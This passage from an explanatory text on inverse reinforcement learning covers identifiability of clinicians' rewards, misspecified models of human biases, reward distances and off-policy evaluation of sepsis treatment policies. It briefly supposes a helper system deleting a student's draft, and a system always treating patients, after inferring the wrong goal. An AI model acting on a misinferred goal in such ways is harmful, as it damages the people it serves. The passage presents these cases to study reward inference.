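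Kalouptsidi and colleagues show the danger with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market. If researchers set the firm's fixed costs to zero, being in the market looks very profitable, so the estimated entry cost has to be high to explain why the firm doesn't enter more often. The model then exaggerates the effects of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage. If researchers instead set the firm's scrap value to zero, the model can predict changes in the wrong direction.

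Van der Laan and colleagues generalize the method by fixing the average reward under a reference policy in each state. A researcher might estimate that average from other data in which rewards were observed. The fixed value would then be evidence about the reward and not just a convention.

### Restricting the form of the reward

Researchers can also limit what the reward can depend on. The Hotz–Miller estimates assume that treatment lowers the reward by the same amount in both states and that normal pressure has a fixed benefit. With two unknowns and two facts, there is one answer, but researchers can't use the record to test the assumptions. If there are more states than unknowns, a reward of the wrong form will often fail to fit the record, so researchers have some chance of noticing the error.

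Many machine-learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues show how to check whether such a reward can explain a policy. If it can, the reward is identifiable up to a constant, as long as actions have sufficiently varied effects. No state-only reward can explain the two-state record. At normal pressure, treating and waiting lead to the same future, so under a state-only reward clinicians would choose each half the time. They treat only 10% of the time, so they must care about the action itself.

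Adversarial IRL relies on this restriction. Its score, f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), equals ln π(a | s) once the learned policy matches the expert's, and h is supposed to absorb the potential. Kang shows that g is then the true reward, up to a constant, only under four conditions:

- **The reward depends only on the state.** If g can depend on the action too, any h will fit, because g can make up the difference.
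- **Each action has a fully predictable result.** In the two-state example, a treated patient with low pressure may or may not recover. For f to equal ln 0.8 in both cases, h has to be the same for both states. But then f is also the same for treating and waiting, although waiting requires ln 0.2. No g and h can fit.
- **Choices link all the states.** Two states are linked if some earlier state can lead to either one, depending on the action, and a chain of such links has to connect every state. If the state includes whether it is day or night and the two simply alternate, no decision can affect which comes next. Adding a bonus to every night state would then leave behaviour unchanged.
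- **Training reaches an exact match.** Otherwise, f partly reflects the flaws of the learned policy.

Cao and colleagues add that the original paper on adversarial IRL was imprecise about how actions enter the linking condition, and that its result doesn't hold on some readings. For example, if only one action is ever available, we learn nothing about the reward from watching someone choose it.

Some newer versions handle uncertain outcomes by replacing h(s′) with its predicted average. They still need actions whose effects vary enough to rule out every potential except a constant. The simulated ant that learned to crawl with two disabled legs probably met these conditions more closely than patients do, because simulated physics is much more predictable.

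### Watching the same people under different conditions

If people keep the same reward but face a different transition model, potentials that cancel in one environment usually won't cancel in the other. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour observed in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discounts, identifies the reward up to a constant. In the example, a researcher could record how often clinicians treat low pressure after the improved drug arrives. A rate of 88% would support reward B, and a rate of 75% would support reward A.

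The method assumes that the clinicians' aims haven't changed and that they already understand the new drug. Comparing two hospitals instead would require both sets of clinicians to have the same aims.

The environments also have to differ enough for the two rewards to predict measurably different behaviour. Suppose the drug's success rate rises from 80% to only 82%. Clinicians would then treat low pressure 79.5% of the time under reward A and 81.2% under reward B. Even with everything else known exactly, this gap would reach two standard errors only after more than 2,000 decisions, compared with about 40 for a drug that always works.

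In *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, Liu and Lin (2026) studied airlines' decisions to enter routes, where the payoffs may also depend on what a rival does. They conclude that a comparison between payoffs can be identifiable without being measured precisely. Even the most favourable identifiable comparison had an interval 52.7 units wide on the log-odds scale, while observed behaviour covered a range of only 8.9.

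Some environments reveal more about a goal than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small simulated environments. A reward learned in one worked in both, but a reward learned in the other could fail elsewhere, even with unlimited ideal feedback.

A known end point can help in the same way. In the last row of the earlier table, nothing after the decision counts, so the choice depends only on immediate rewards. Clinicians would treat 91% of the time under reward A and 29% under reward B. Cao and colleagues prove that changes in behaviour as the end approaches can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the researcher knows the value of each final state, and actions have varied enough effects. Magnac and Thesmar show that assuming an end date isn't enough if the reward can change over time.

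Hospital stays end, but clinicians care about what happens to patients afterwards. It would therefore be unreasonable to assume that the value of leaving hospital in a given condition is zero, and the actual value is unknown.

### Using other evidence

Once the policy and transition model are known, inferring the goal still requires knowing how good it is to be in each state. Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices to measure this for farmland. An earlier study had set some of the costs of switching between land uses to zero because there was little guidance about what they should be. The resale prices were inconsistent with that assumption.

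Patients' health has no resale price, but researchers could ask clinicians, for example, how many needless treatments at normal pressure would be worth accepting to bring one patient from low pressure to normal now. Every reward that fits subtracts 2.20 for each needless treatment, so an answer of three would put D at 6.6, close to reward B. This assumes that clinicians' answers reflect what drives their decisions at the bedside and that the 2.20 reflects a real dislike of needless treatment.

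Less precise judgements can help too. If clinicians agree that normal pressure is at least as good as low pressure, D can't be negative, which rules out reward A. If they also agree that giving the drug has no immediate appeal of its own, D must be at least 3.9, which also rules out the log of the policy. Reward B and the Hotz–Miller reward remain possible.

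## When the assumed model of the person is wrong

The rewards inferred so far rest on the assumptions that clinicians follow the softmax choice rule and that they know how well the drug works. Economists call the second assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. When the assumed link from goals to behaviour differs from the real one, the model is misspecified, and a clinician's mistake can look like a preference.

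Suppose clinicians have reward B from the last section, under which low pressure is bad and giving the drug is slightly unpleasant. They believe that the drug raises the chance of recovery from 40% to 80%, so they treat low pressure 80% of the time. In this hospital, however, it raises the chance only to 50%. A researcher estimates the 50% correctly from the record and assumes that clinicians know it too. To make things easier, suppose the researcher also knows the true reward for waiting in both states. This fixes the gap in value between normal and low pressure at 6.4, and the immediate reward for treating, compared with waiting, is then

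r(L, T) − r(L, W) = 1.39 − 0.9 × (q − 0.4) × 6.4

where q is the chance of recovery that clinicians expect from the drug. The answer depends heavily on q:

| Chance of recovery that clinicians expect | Immediate reward for treating, compared with waiting |
|---|---|
| 50% | +0.8 |
| 60% | +0.2 |
| 80% | −0.9 |
| 90% | −1.5 |

The researcher uses 50% and concludes that clinicians like giving the drug, when they actually dislike it and overrate its benefit. Both explanations fit the record perfectly. But if the clinicians saw the true figures, they would treat low pressure only 46% of the time, while the researcher would predict no change because he or she assumes they already know them. The drug is so weak that waiting is slightly better under the clinicians' real reward, but a system that maximized the inferred reward would always treat.

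### Splitting behaviour into goals and biases

Behaviour alone can't separate people's biases from their goals, so inferring both from behaviour doesn't fix a wrong model of the person. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, false beliefs and biases. A planner and a reward fit if together they produce the observed policy.

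Any reward at all can fit, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the observed policy anyway. Some of the splits that fit are plainly absurd. For clinicians who always treat low pressure and never treat normal pressure, they include these:

| Split | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Follows the same routine whatever the reward |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever clinicians do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
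| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever clinicians do, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

In the second split, every choice clinicians make is correct, and in the third, every choice is a mistake. Another split reverses both the true reward and the true planner. Clinicians who want their patients to recover, and mostly succeed, behave exactly like clinicians who want their patients to stay ill and mostly fail.

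Observing clinicians with a new drug can reduce the ambiguity under a correct model, but it doesn't help here, because the reversed clinicians would make the same choices as the real ones with every drug and in every hospital. Whatever policy a system adopts, there is some reward under which its regret, the value it loses compared with the best policy, is at least half the largest regret possible.

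Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies both planner and reward, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits will generate the policy once a program applies the planner to the reward, which takes only a few more instructions. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
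2. A few instructions also turn the policy into any of the three splits in the table, so these are among the simplest explanations there are.
3. Reversing the true pair takes two minus signs, so the true reward and its opposite are about equally simple.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the exact strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

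The first three steps hold in any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that views of what is rational differ across cultures and that people contradict their own earlier answers. But the third step alone defeats the appeal to simplicity, because even if the true split were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only slightly more complex.

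Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann get similar results when they count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three splits in the table, but a split that used one of them for half of all situations and another for the rest could still meet the requirement.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

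Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, then trying to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the "easy" goal inference problem because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it far from solved.

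Christiano's argument concerns systems meant to do better than the people they learn from. Researchers normally judge a model by how well it predicts, but a perfect model of a clinician would only reproduce the clinician's decisions. To improve on clinicians, a system has to identify which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". Predictive accuracy can't identify the mistakes, because a model can predict a decision equally well whether it treats the decision as a mistake or as a preference. He doubts that describing all of people's imperfections would be any easier than describing all their behaviour. He also thinks cognitive science may eventually show that the question wasn't well defined.

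Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks such as driving, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is roughly right. He doesn't expect the same approach to work for designing a city or running a company. Choosing a vasopressor dose seems closer to driving, because the aims are few and blood pressure responds quickly, while deciding how long to continue intensive care for a dying patient is probably closer to designing a city.

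### Assumptions that narrow the choice

These arguments show that to infer people's goals, researchers need some assumption about how people plan, and that they can't get it from behaviour alone. Inference may still be possible with such an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as reasonable behaviour. People constantly judge each other's aims and mistakes, and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

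Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, set out modest versions. They first assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough, because someone who consistently pursued the opposite of their reward would meet it too. They then add one of two further assumptions:

- **The person is close to optimal.** This excludes the reversed reward, under which people would be doing almost as badly as possible.
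- **The researcher knows the person's goal in some tasks.** Behaviour in those tasks reveals the person's biases, which the researcher can then allow for in other tasks.

A hospital could create tasks with known goals by asking clinicians to treat simulated patients and giving them a specific aim, such as keeping blood pressure above 65 mmHg at the lowest total dose. This assumes that clinicians plan the same way at the bedside, which they may not. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks because they use shortcuts specific to each.

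Asking people what they want doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Even with Christiano's imaginary table, which contains every answer the person would give to every question, a researcher still needs an assumption about how those answers relate to what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people describe their values. But answers in an interview and decisions at four in the morning are likely to contain different errors, so if both point to the same goal, they are better evidence together than either is alone.

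Another source of evidence is how someone reached a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to stay in. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but someone who could see her reasoning could tell which was true. A log of which test results a clinician opened before deciding might give some of this information. A researcher would still have to interpret the log, just as someone reading Alice's thoughts would need to know which of them were about the cards.

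### How wrong a model can be

No assumption about people will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how the standard models can be wrong and still, with unlimited data, yield a reward that meets each of two criteria. The weaker criterion requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

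They consider both forms of the softmax rule. In one, people expect their later choices to be optimal, as in the original Bayesian IRL. In the other, people expect their later choices to be as noisy as the present one, as in the two-state example.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated under the weaker standard | Errors tolerated under the stronger standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None; it fails even when the model is correct |
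| Softmax, later choices optimal | Any, if every action has some chance and the best action is the most likely | A wrong noise scale only |
| Softmax, later choices equally noisy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong noise scale only |

To find only the best policy, it is enough to meet the condition in the second row, that people choose the best action most often. They can do this while departing from the softmax formula in many ways. But systematic errors can violate the condition. For example, the clinicians who overrate the drug usually treat low pressure when waiting would be better.

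None of the three models is robust to a wrong transition model. A wrong discount is also a problem whenever actions affect what happens next, because potential shaping cancels out at only one discount. In the two-state example with the original drug, suppose again that the researcher knows the reward for waiting. With the correct discount of 0.9, the inferred reward for treating low pressure is −0.9. It is −1.3 if the researcher assumes a discount of 0.98, and +0.5 if they assume 0.5, which makes an unpleasant treatment appear pleasant. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, and it is worrying because researchers often choose the discount somewhat arbitrarily.

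Their standard is strict, however, because any change in which policies are best counts as a failure. They expect that a nearly correct discount would usually lead to a nearly correct reward, but this analysis doesn't cover that case.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the size of the error instead. When actions can take any value in a range, as doses can, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. Suppose the record contains a dose of 7.31 mL, and that clinicians with one unusual goal are strongly drawn to doses extremely close to 7.31 mL. This range is so narrow that the model still predicts their overall behaviour almost exactly. Yet the recorded dose is strong evidence for the unusual goal, and a researcher who doesn't know about the quirk will infer a different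 one. Hong and colleagues prove that some such quirk exists for any dataset and any assumed model, but it has to coincide with exactly the actions that were recorded, which is unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to the reward. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. Then

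expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average gap between the real and assumed policies

The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the states that people reach. The constant c is larger when different rewards lead to more sharply different behaviour. Under this condition, improving the model of the person steadily lowers the limit on the error.

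The limits can be very loose, though. Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on how far false beliefs about transitions can move the policy. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, it is 400 times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the size of the error in beliefs. This guarantees that the change in policy shrinks to zero as beliefs approach the truth, but it gives little idea of how large the change is before then.

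Hong and colleagues also tested ten people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. Players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. The researchers cloned the players' behaviour, then tried assumed models ranging from a near-perfect player to the clone. The closer the model was to the clone, the more accurate the inferred reward became, with no sudden large errors. However, the reward in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad. The researchers also assume that a correct model would identify the reward uniquely, which isn't true for hospital records. They warn that anyone who relies on their limit when its condition fails could make catastrophic errors without noticing.

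A model can also be wrong about which options a person had. In their 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic. For example, if a model assumes a drug was available when the pharmacy had run out, a clinician who didn't give it will look like one who prefers not to.

### When biased behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a perfectly rational person is often not the easiest to learn from. They simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, and asking wouldn't settle it, since biases may affect the answers too. The simulated people had various biases, including optimism, short-sightedness and overconfidence in their control over events. When the researcher knew the bias exactly, every type except a distorted perception of gains and losses had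 some strength at which behaviour in 20 small random environments revealed more about the reward than rational behaviour did.

One of their simulations shows why. A driver has to merge into traffic, and the researcher wants to know how much the driver cares about speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever their preference, so the merge reveals almost nothing about it. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little to them, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. The three-step driver's behaviour gave about half of the information needed to identify the right reward among four possible ones, while the seven-step driver's gave less than 1%.

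The benefit depends on knowing the person's bias. When Chan and colleagues assumed the softmax rule for people with other biases, the inferred reward was often less accurate than their guess before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A researcher who assumes the softmax rule would wrongly conclude that the larger reward isn't much better.

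Assuming the right type of bias often worked better than assuming the softmax rule, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a limited planning horizon and a steep discount, also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness. Like Hong and colleagues' more hopeful results, this suggests that a roughly correct model of a bias is worth having. But most of Chan and colleagues' evidence comes from very small environments, and none from real people.

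### Building in known biases

If researchers know which biases to expect, they can include them in the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight of a reward after d days is 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so a person would choose $100 today instead. But the same person would choose $110 in 31 days (worth $3.44 today) over $100 in 30 days (worth $3.23). People who discount this way make plans they later abandon.

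In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and stops there instead. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the café. Given a person's path, the program calculates the probability of each of many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise. In another example, someone eats doughnuts on two of three occasions. A model that leaves out temptation implies that they prefer doughnuts, but the full model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café.

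That is only a little better than a coin toss, which shows the drawback of the approach. A richer model allows more explanations of the same choices, so it needs more data or stronger starting assumptions. For instance, if the noodle shop is closed, Beth's detour could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain Alice's or Beth's path after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. Participants rated explanations involving temptation highest. So the model reflects how people ordinarily explain each other's behaviour, though that doesn't prove those explanations are right.

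### Learning biases from data

Assuming the wrong bias can also lead a researcher to infer the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. A researcher who assumed hyperbolic discounting instead might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a system designed to help might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

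One way to avoid choosing a bias in advance is to train a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a reward and a map of a simple navigation task, and outputs a policy. One version first trains the network on tasks with known rewards until it reproduces the person's behaviour, including their biases. It then freezes the network and adjusts the reward in each new task until the network's policy matches what the person did. The other version needs no known rewards but pushes the planner towards optimal behaviour.

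Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but the network only approximated planning, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve along with neural planners, so its disadvantage may be smaller today. Even with better networks, the method would still need tasks with known goals or people who are close to optimal.

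Jarrett and colleagues' inverse decision modelling is a compromise between the two approaches. It learns a small set of parameters that describe how a person's behaviour departs from an ideal. In their worked example, which covers people with limited rationality, the parameters can represent poor choices of action, biased beliefs and imperfect knowledge of the environment. These parameters are easier to interpret than a neural network, but what counts as a bias depends on the ideal the researcher chose.

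### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

The first equation in this section links what clinicians want to what they believe. A researcher can use it to infer the reward from an assumed belief, or the belief from a known reward. For example, if the researcher knew that the unpleasantness of treating was 0.9 for clinicians, the 80% treatment rate would imply that they expect the drug to work 80% of the time. The drug works 50% of the time in the record, so they would be overestimating it.

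Sport is a good place to try this because the goal is usually clear. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues analyzed professional tennis players' serves. The researchers assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. From the score and the direction of each serve, they then inferred how players believe their choice of direction affects their chances of winning. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take, because too many beliefs would remain possible even with a known reward.

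Medicine rarely has such a clear measure of success. The nearest equivalent may be a treatment protocol that gives staff a fixed target, such as a range for blood glucose, although staff may also care about side effects or workload. Researchers can also ask clinicians how often they expect a drug to work. This is easier to answer than a question about what they value, and researchers can compare the answers with patients' outcomes.

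## Testing a model before it is used

A model of clinicians' decisions may be wrong about what they do or why they do it, or its recommendations may harm patients. Each of these three errors needs its own test, because a model that passes one test can still fail the others.

### Predicting held-out decisions

The basic test of a copied policy is its log loss on patients who weren't in the training data. In the two-state example, the clinicians' true policy has an average log loss of 0.35 per decision, while a model that gives every patient a 19% chance of treatment has an average of 0.48. No model that uses only blood pressure can average below 0.35, because the remaining loss comes from variation in the clinicians' own choices.

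The 19% model is well calibrated overall, but not within either blood-pressure group. Researchers should therefore check calibration separately in the groups that matter, such as the sickest patients and each hospital. These checks are less precise in small groups. If a correct model predicts a 70% chance of treatment for each of 50 patients, the share who get it could easily be anywhere from 57% to 83%.

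A policy that passes describes practice in places like those in the data. Whether that practice helps patients is a separate question.

### Why matching actions cannot validate a reward

Testing an inferred reward in the same way, by comparing the policy it implies with held-out decisions, cannot distinguish between rewards that imply the same policy. All four rewards in the earlier table for the two-state example have a log loss of 0.35, although they differ on whether clinicians mind low pressure.

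A bad match is more informative than a good one because it can count against a reward, whereas a good match can't confirm one. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez's readable reward matched fewer of clinicians' actions than a cloned policy did, so either the reward or the assumed link from reward to behaviour was missing something.

### Simulated decision-makers

Researchers don't know a real clinician's reward, so they simulate the decisions of clinicians whose reward they have chosen and check whether the method recovers it. Suppose the simulated clinicians have reward B, under which low pressure is bad, and the method sets the reward for waiting to zero in both states. The method will return reward A, under which low pressure is preferable. It will still reproduce the 80% and the 10% exactly, so researchers can detect the error only by comparing the returned reward with the known one.

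If the simulated clinicians follow every assumption of the method, a successful test shows only that the program works and that there is enough data. A harder test breaks the assumptions one at a time, for example by making the simulated clinicians overrate the drug, respond to a sign that isn't in the record, or disagree with each other. This shows which violations the method can tolerate, but not which ones occur among real clinicians.

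### Measuring the distance between two rewards

A method may return a reward that looks wrong but differs from the true reward only by potential shaping, which does not change which treatment choices are best while treatments work as they do now. A useful measure of the distance between two rewards should ignore such differences.

Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed one in 2021, called EPIC. It replaces each reward with

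r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn at random. If someone adds a potential to the reward, it appears in all four terms and cancels. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards, which also removes differences of scale, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposites.

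EPIC doesn't use the transition model, so it can count harmless differences as real ones. The earlier example of a reward that is 1 higher if the patient recovers and 4 lower if not is one of these, since the changes average zero with the present drug. STARC, a family of distances from 2024 that Skalse and Abate use in their work on misspecification, averages over the real transitions. One version has three steps:

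1. Choose a reference policy, and replace each reward with r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − V(s), where V is the value under that policy. This is how much better the action is than following the reference policy, and potentials cancel.
2. Divide the results by their overall size, so that doubling a reward changes nothing.
3. Measure the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers.

With "always wait" as the reference policy, waiting scores 0 in both states. With today's drug, treating scores 2.37 at low pressure and −2.20 at normal pressure under both reward A and reward B, so the distance between the two rewards is zero. With the drug that always works, treating at low pressure still scores 2.37 under A but 4.01 under B, and the distance is 0.25, on a scale where opposite rewards are 2 apart. So if a method returns A when the true reward is B, the error doesn't affect comparisons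 between policies with today's drug, but the answer may not carry over to the new one.

STARC distances also put an upper limit on the value someone could lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other. A distance above zero is a warning, but it doesn't prove that any value would be lost. Here, treating low pressure with the new drug is still the best choice under both rewards.

These distances compare two rewards, so they can't directly measure the error for real clinicians, whose true reward is unknown. But they can show whether rewards inferred from two hospitals, or from two halves of the same data, agree.

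### Predicting behaviour after a change

A reward is supposed to explain behaviour in conditions that the record doesn't cover, so the most demanding test is to predict such behaviour in advance. The researcher fits the reward to data from before a new drug, protocol or price was introduced, then uses it, without refitting it, to predict what clinicians will do afterwards. A cloned policy is the benchmark, because it predicts that clinicians will make the same choices as before in any given state.

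The change must be one for which the candidate rewards predict different responses, such as the arrival of the drug that always works. All four rewards predict the same response to a new form that makes treating patients more of a nuisance, so if that prediction were correct, they would all do better than the clone, but the test would not show which reward is right.

Clinicians also have to know about the change, or a correct reward may appear to fail. A successful test supports the combination of the reward and the assumed model of how people choose, not the reward alone.

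### Estimating results from old records

Before trying out a new policy, a hospital would like to know how patients would do under it. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from records that another policy produced. The simplest method, importance weighting, gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to fit the new policy. A patient's weight is the product, over all their decisions, of

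π_new(a | s) / π_b(a | s)

where π_b is the behaviour policy. The estimate is the average of weight times total discounted reward.

Suppose a new policy always takes an action that clinicians choose 60% of the time. Over ten decisions, about 0.6% of records (0.6¹⁰) match the policy at every step. That is about 121 records in 20,000, and each gets a weight of about 165. Over twenty decisions, we would expect fewer than one matching record.

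The effective sample size shows how many equally weighted records would give about the same precision:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size of the 121 records is 121, because their weights are equal. Suppose instead that one of those patients twice received a treatment that clinicians choose only 10% of the time in that situation, and the new policy agrees with both choices. This patient's weight is then 36 times each other patient's, and the effective sample size falls to 17. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the total weight instead of the number of records. This makes the estimate more stable but introduces a small bias, and it doesn't increase the number of matching patients.

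The denominator of each weight is the behaviour policy's probability of the observed choice, which researchers have to estimate, usually by cloning. If the clone gives a probability of 50% to a choice whose true probability is 60%, the weight becomes 1.2 times its correct value. Ten such errors make it 6.2 times its correct value. If the weights are inflated equally for everyone, dividing by the total weight removes the error. If they are inflated only for the sickest patients, those patients' outcomes count about six times as much as they should relative to everyone else's. This is the main reason to check calibration by subgroup before evaluating a policy.

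Matsson and colleagues multiplied the inverse probabilities of the treatments that arthritis patients had received over up to ten visits. The resulting weights grew much faster when the model used only the last treatment, or the last treatment and the patient's current condition, than when it used the full history. A better model of clinicians' choices can therefore make the weights less extreme. But a model that predicts usual practice more confidently also gives departures from it a lower probability, so it helps least with policies that depart from usual practice, which are often the ones worth evaluating.

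### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

Researchers can instead fit a transition model and simulate the new policy. This method uses every record and gives stable estimates, but the model may be badly wrong about treatments that clinicians rarely gave.

Doubly robust estimates combine the two methods by starting with the model's prediction and adding the weighted average of its errors on the recorded patients. Suppose 100 patients have low pressure, clinicians treat 80, and 64 of those recover. We want the recovery rate if everyone were treated, which is 80%.

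| What the researcher gets wrong | Importance weighting | Model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts 70% recovery | 80% | 70% | 80% |
| The behaviour policy is put at 50% instead of 80% | 128% | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 128% | 70% | 86% |

In the first row, each treated patient has a weight of 1.25. Eight more of them recover than the model predicts, which adds 8 × 1.25 ÷ 100, or 10 percentage points, and raises the estimate from 70% to 80%. The estimate is right if either the model's predictions or the weights are right, which explains the name.

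All three methods assume that the recorded state contains everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, clinicians treated only the 50 who were pale, and 25 of the 100 went into shock. To evaluate a policy of never treating, importance weighting counts the 50 untreated patients twice and predicts 10 cases of shock. A model fitted to the same record and the doubly robust estimate also predict 10. The true figure is 35. The effective sample size of 50 is adequate and the three estimates agree, but they make never treating look better than the clinicians' policy when it would put 10 more patients into shock. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* treats agreement between estimators as a diagnostic and not as a reason to ignore the assumptions they share.

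### The AI Clinician

The best-known dispute about this kind of evidence concerns the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They sorted sepsis patients into 750 states and chose a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, rather than inferring clinicians' goals. The resulting policy tended to give less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians did. Its estimated value, calculated by importance weighting, was higher than that of the clinicians' policy. In a separate set of American hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose doses had matched the policy's.

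Omer Gottesman and colleagues described problems with such evaluations in papers from 2018 and 2019, including unrecorded information and the small number of patients whose treatment matches a new policy over many decisions. Comparing mortality by how closely patients' doses matched the policy's is also unreliable. The sickest patients tend to get the largest doses, so a policy of giving little or nothing will match the treatment of patients who were going to survive anyway.

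Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) reviewed the system's advice for individual patients and found some of it hard to justify clinically. A system can have a high estimated average value and still give some patients bad advice, so reviewing individual cases can catch errors that don't show up in the estimate.

Komorowski and colleagues replied in 2019 with a longer account of their methods. They had presented the system as an aid to doctors and called for prospective trials, which is a fair answer to fears about unsupervised use but doesn't make the estimate more reliable. Three of the system's five creators also co-wrote Gottesman's 2019 guidelines, so the two sides agreed on much of what would count as good evidence.

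In 2022, a team that included some of the system's creators tested it for four kinds of hazardous decision that clinicians had helped define. The system made three of the four kinds less often than the clinicians in the records did. This test is useful evidence about safety because it doesn't depend on estimating who would have survived, but it covers only dangers that someone thought of in advance.

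### Vasopressin timing

In a more recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used better data and more checks. They asked when patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor, should also get vasopressin. The reward, which they too chose, combined death with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ failure and norepinephrine dose. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

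The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the test patients, compared with 31% in practice. It would typically have done so at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37. The rule performed better than actual practice when evaluated by weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis, care that agreed with the rule was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91).

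Some of the checks were reassuring. For example, agreement with the rule had no clear association with whether deaths fell in odd or even hours, which it shouldn't affect. Others were less reassuring, because the association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps, with equal weights on the parts of the reward, or with a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99. An unrecorded variable linked to a 1.46-fold difference in both following the rule and dying could explain the whole result. That is a small difference compared with the invented example above, where being pale raised the risk of shock sixfold without treatment.

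Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, raise further problems. The scoring subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each fall in norepinephrine dose, so small gains over many hours could outweigh a death. The part of the patient's state that changed over time consisted of 14 current measurements and left out trends and antibiotics. The simple rules used for comparison started vasopressin unusually late, for instance at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and a threshold of 0.25 would have been a fairer test. They also note that earlier randomized trials, taken together, suggested a much smaller effect on deaths, with a relative risk of 0.95 and an interval that included no effect. The critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that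 reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

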